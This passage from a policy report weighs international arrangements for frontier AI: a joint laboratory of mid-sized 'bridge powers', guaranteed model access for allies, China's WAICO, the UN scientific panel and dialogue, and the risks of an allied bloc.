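Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of what they call "AI bridge powers", countries with strong research, data and computing but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. Their blueprint does not list members, though most of its examples are European. It leaves many decisions to the founders but suggests some general features:

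- **Membership.** Founding members would have the most say, and other countries could join as research partners.
- **Funding.** Members could pay in money, computing power, data or staff, as they do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Larger contributors might get wider rights to use the model.
- **Computing.** Several countries' data centres would share the work, but the staff would gather at a few main sites.
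- **Management.** Governments would oversee appointed leaders who could make decisions quickly, because slow consensus has held back earlier joint projects.
- **Control of the model.** The founders could license it to members, run it centrally for them, publish it, or combine these methods.

#### Whether it could reach the frontier

The G7 countries other than the United States start far behind the United States and China in computing power. In October 2025, the clusters that Epoch AI tracks in those countries had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China.

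European plans would narrow the gap. The blueprint relies on five "gigafactories", large data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, opening by 2027. If each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one gigafactory could complete a training run as large as Grok 4's, estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in about 145 days. Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips, would need about 20 months. The group could therefore match the largest known run of mid-2025 roughly two years later, if the gigafactories open on time and are not used for other work during the run. Newer chips would shorten the run, but a frontier developer also needs computing power for experiments, failed attempts and customers.

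Money seems a smaller obstacle. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Ten countries splitting both costs equally would each pay about $2.7 billion. But they would have to pay again for each new generation, and the projections only extend past trends.

The blueprint's evidence on talent is less convincing than it looks. The blueprint finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California, whether or not she would go home. Qian's figures on Chinese-born researchers in the United States suggest that most people who emigrate stay.

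The blueprint responds that the group could pursue new methods instead of copying the American companies, as DeepSeek did when it came close to the frontier at lower cost. The group could also specialise in reliable models for governments, hospitals and other careful customers. This approach could produce a useful model a year or two behind the best, but it is much less likely to produce the best one. A member that wants only a model slightly behind the frontier can already download a Chinese one for free.

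Even a successful laboratory would still need American chips unless its members also invested in chipmaking, as the blueprint acknowledges.

#### Whether members would trust each other with the weights

If the weights stay at one or two sites, every other member depends on the host government. France could in principle cut off Canada, much as the United States cut off everyone in June. If each member keeps its own copy, no host can do this, but thieves have more targets. If each site has a 2% chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year rises from 2% with one site to about 18% with ten similar sites.

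The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would not have stayed secret if it had excluded allies, because several of its spies were American, as Belfield notes. It is still the usual example given to warn against sharing secrets with allies, since Klaus Fuchs, perhaps its most damaging Soviet spy, was a British citizen. Belfield also cites five levels of protection that the research institute RAND has defined for model weights. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A shared laboratory would need the fourth or fifth to keep out a hostile state. That could mean vetting employees' private lives and banning personal phones, which would make it harder to attract the researchers that the blueprint is meant to bring home.

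A compromise would be to keep a few copies of the model under joint control. Belfield describes chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it with a secret digital key. The same idea might let members share control of a finished model, but any member could then stop the others from using it. Members would also have to agree whether their armed forces may use the model, since Abecassis and colleagues count military strength among the benefits.

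CERN and Airbus, the precedents that supporters mention most, did not face this problem in the same form. CERN's research has little direct military use, and a customer who owns an Airbus plane cannot copy it. Close allies do share military intelligence, so this kind of trust is possible, but it took them decades to build.

### Guaranteed access for allies

A less ambitious option is for a supplier state to promise its allies continued access to its companies' models. The promise would need to specify which models and users it covers and how soon after an American release the allies get access, and require notice and consultation before any restriction. To help in a case like the Fable 5 order, it would also have to exempt certain users, such as cybersecurity agencies, from emergency measures.

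A supplier gives up little by making a promise that covers hosted models, but the ally still relies on the supplier to keep it. For stronger protection, the developer could place a copy of the weights at a guarded site in the allied country. The copy would still work after a cut-off, but it would not receive updates. The US government would want assurance that the weights could not leak, and American officials have already complained about some of the foreign partners that received Mythos.

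The United States has both shared nuclear weapons technology with allies and withheld it. British submarines carry American-made Trident missiles, which are among the most sensitive US weapons. But Belfield recalls that the United States refused Britain and Canada access to the bomb after the war, although both had given research and scientists to the Manhattan Project. Allies that help a project early are not guaranteed a share of the results unless the terms are settled first.

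The EU's short-lived agreement with Anthropic on Mythos 5 shows why the promise has to come from a government, since a company must obey its own country's government. The European Commission wants more regular arrangements but does not yet have them.

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a broader agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The declaration is part of an American initiative called Pax Silica. According to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), it aims to protect the technology and infrastructure behind AI and to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later.

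The commitments that Anews lists do not include a promise of access to models. The signatories did agree to set up working groups on AI adoption and on security, where allies could raise the subject. Allies have something to offer in return, because the declaration is meant to secure supply chains that run through their countries.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. Chinese officials called it a "useful supplement" to the United Nations, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement on China's behalf on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)).

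Twenty-nine countries signed that day, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Beijing news site Qianlong reported that eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Georgia and Tanzania, joined two weeks later. By November there were 38 signatories.

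China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily), making China the first country to ratify it. Russia's government accepted it later that month, Vesti.ru reports. It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as its starting date, but also as the date of Russia's own decree.

WAICO's main functions are to align technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source AI, according to the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, said in November that it would focus on practical help for developing countries (Yicai). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes it as a developing-country counterpart to a partnership linked to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries.

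These functions do not include inspecting developers or holding back a model. China is the only signatory named in these reports that has developers near the frontier, so WAICO could at most affect Chinese models, which Beijing already regulates at home.

WAICO can make decisions more easily than many international bodies. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, its Council needs two-thirds of members present and tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend and 18 could then pass a decision, which is less than half the membership. These rules also give countries that are not close to China a reason not to join, since they could be outvoted on standards.

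WAICO's influence is more likely to come from the technology its members use. If it helps 30 or 40 countries adopt open-weight Chinese models and the standards that go with them, it will increase China's market share without governing any model. American officials might see this as a Chinese version of their own plan to spread American technology. Member governments may simply see a supplier that offers training and cheap models and cannot switch off the copies they have downloaded.

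### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, and the General Assembly set out their terms in August 2025. The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. In the dialogue, governments and others discuss how to govern AI. The Assembly scheduled the first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both the panel and the dialogue deal only with non-military uses.

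Neither has authority over frontier models. The panel cannot demand a model for testing or see a developer's private results, so it relies on what companies and national institutes publish about the newest models. It could still give governments without their own testers a common set of facts, much as the UN's climate panel does.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

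### Would an allied bloc alarm China?

An alliance that pools American, European and East Asian chips, money and researchers would have a larger lead over China than the United States has alone. Belfield counts this as an advantage, because a project far ahead of its rivals has time to work on safety. But the larger lead would also make China less likely to believe the group's promises of restraint.

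Belfield replies that a joint project would frighten China less than an American one. Washington could not easily hide plans for a surprise attack from a dozen governments and several companies. The partners would also have to tell each other when training runs start and how much compute they use, and could pass some of this information to Beijing.

The reply partly addresses the fear of a secret attack but not the fear of being permanently left behind, because Belfield's plan would deny China the chips it needs to compete at the frontier. The Chinese government already calls American chip controls an attempt to suppress its industry, and it would probably say the same of a treaty that extended them to more countries. The bridge powers' laboratory would be less alarming to China, because it would start far behind and the United States would not be a member.

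### Can a universal body act in time?

The dialogue's first meeting was set for about 22 months after UN members agreed on the panel and dialogue. In little more than half that time, the best models went from failing all of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks to solving most of them.

Supporters reply that the IAEA also began with little power. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not adopt its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding. This delay is a good reason to start early, and it also suggests that an agency founded in 2027 might not have strong powers until about 2040.

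Members of a universal body would have trouble agreeing even on how to vote. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* finds that weighted votes suited bodies with narrow tasks and an obvious measure of each member's importance, such as its exports of a commodity. For frontier AI the obvious measure is computing power. The United States has about 75% of the total, so it could outvote all other members combined, and China and most developing countries would reject that system. The United States would reject a system of one vote per country, which would give it one vote in 193.

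A universal body is therefore better suited to collecting evidence, setting standards and helping poorer countries than to controlling frontier models. Only the few states that can build these models can effectively limit them, though other states would want a say because accidents can cross their borders.

### Would a shared laboratory add another competitor?

A laboratory shared by mid-sized powers would be one more developer trying to catch up, with government backing. It would compete for scarce chips, and the leading developers might hurry to stay ahead of it. Abecassis and colleagues respond that a public project does not have to pursue profit or market share, and that it could push companies to behave better by competing with them for researchers who care about safety.

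Several American and Chinese companies are already racing, so another developer a year or more behind them would probably not change their pace much. The effect on relations between allies may be larger. The US government, which controls the supply of chips the laboratory would need, could come to see it as a way for American methods to leak to China.

The US-led version is meant to reduce the number of competitors. Belfield proposes a gradual shift to selling the best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, so that companies would have to join it to train frontier models. That could slow a race between companies, but it would give one project enormous power, and American companies would have good reason to oppose the plan.

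### American opposition to global rules

The Trump administration opposes any universal AI regulator. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen in November 2026. An inspection agency cannot cover the frontier while the United States, which builds the strongest models, opposes it.

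The administration has accepted some international arrangements. It signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before Trump's Shenzhen speech, and the State Department said that no country could secure the foundations of the new era alone. It has also agreed to an incident channel with China. In each case, the administration chose its partners, kept control of its own models and could leave with few consequences.

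An agreement on guaranteed access could be written to fit that pattern, since it would involve a few friendly governments and could help American companies sell abroad. The promise itself would be the hard part, because Washington would have to give up some of its freedom to withdraw a model at once, as it did in June, and allies would want to know what consequences Washington would face if it broke its word.
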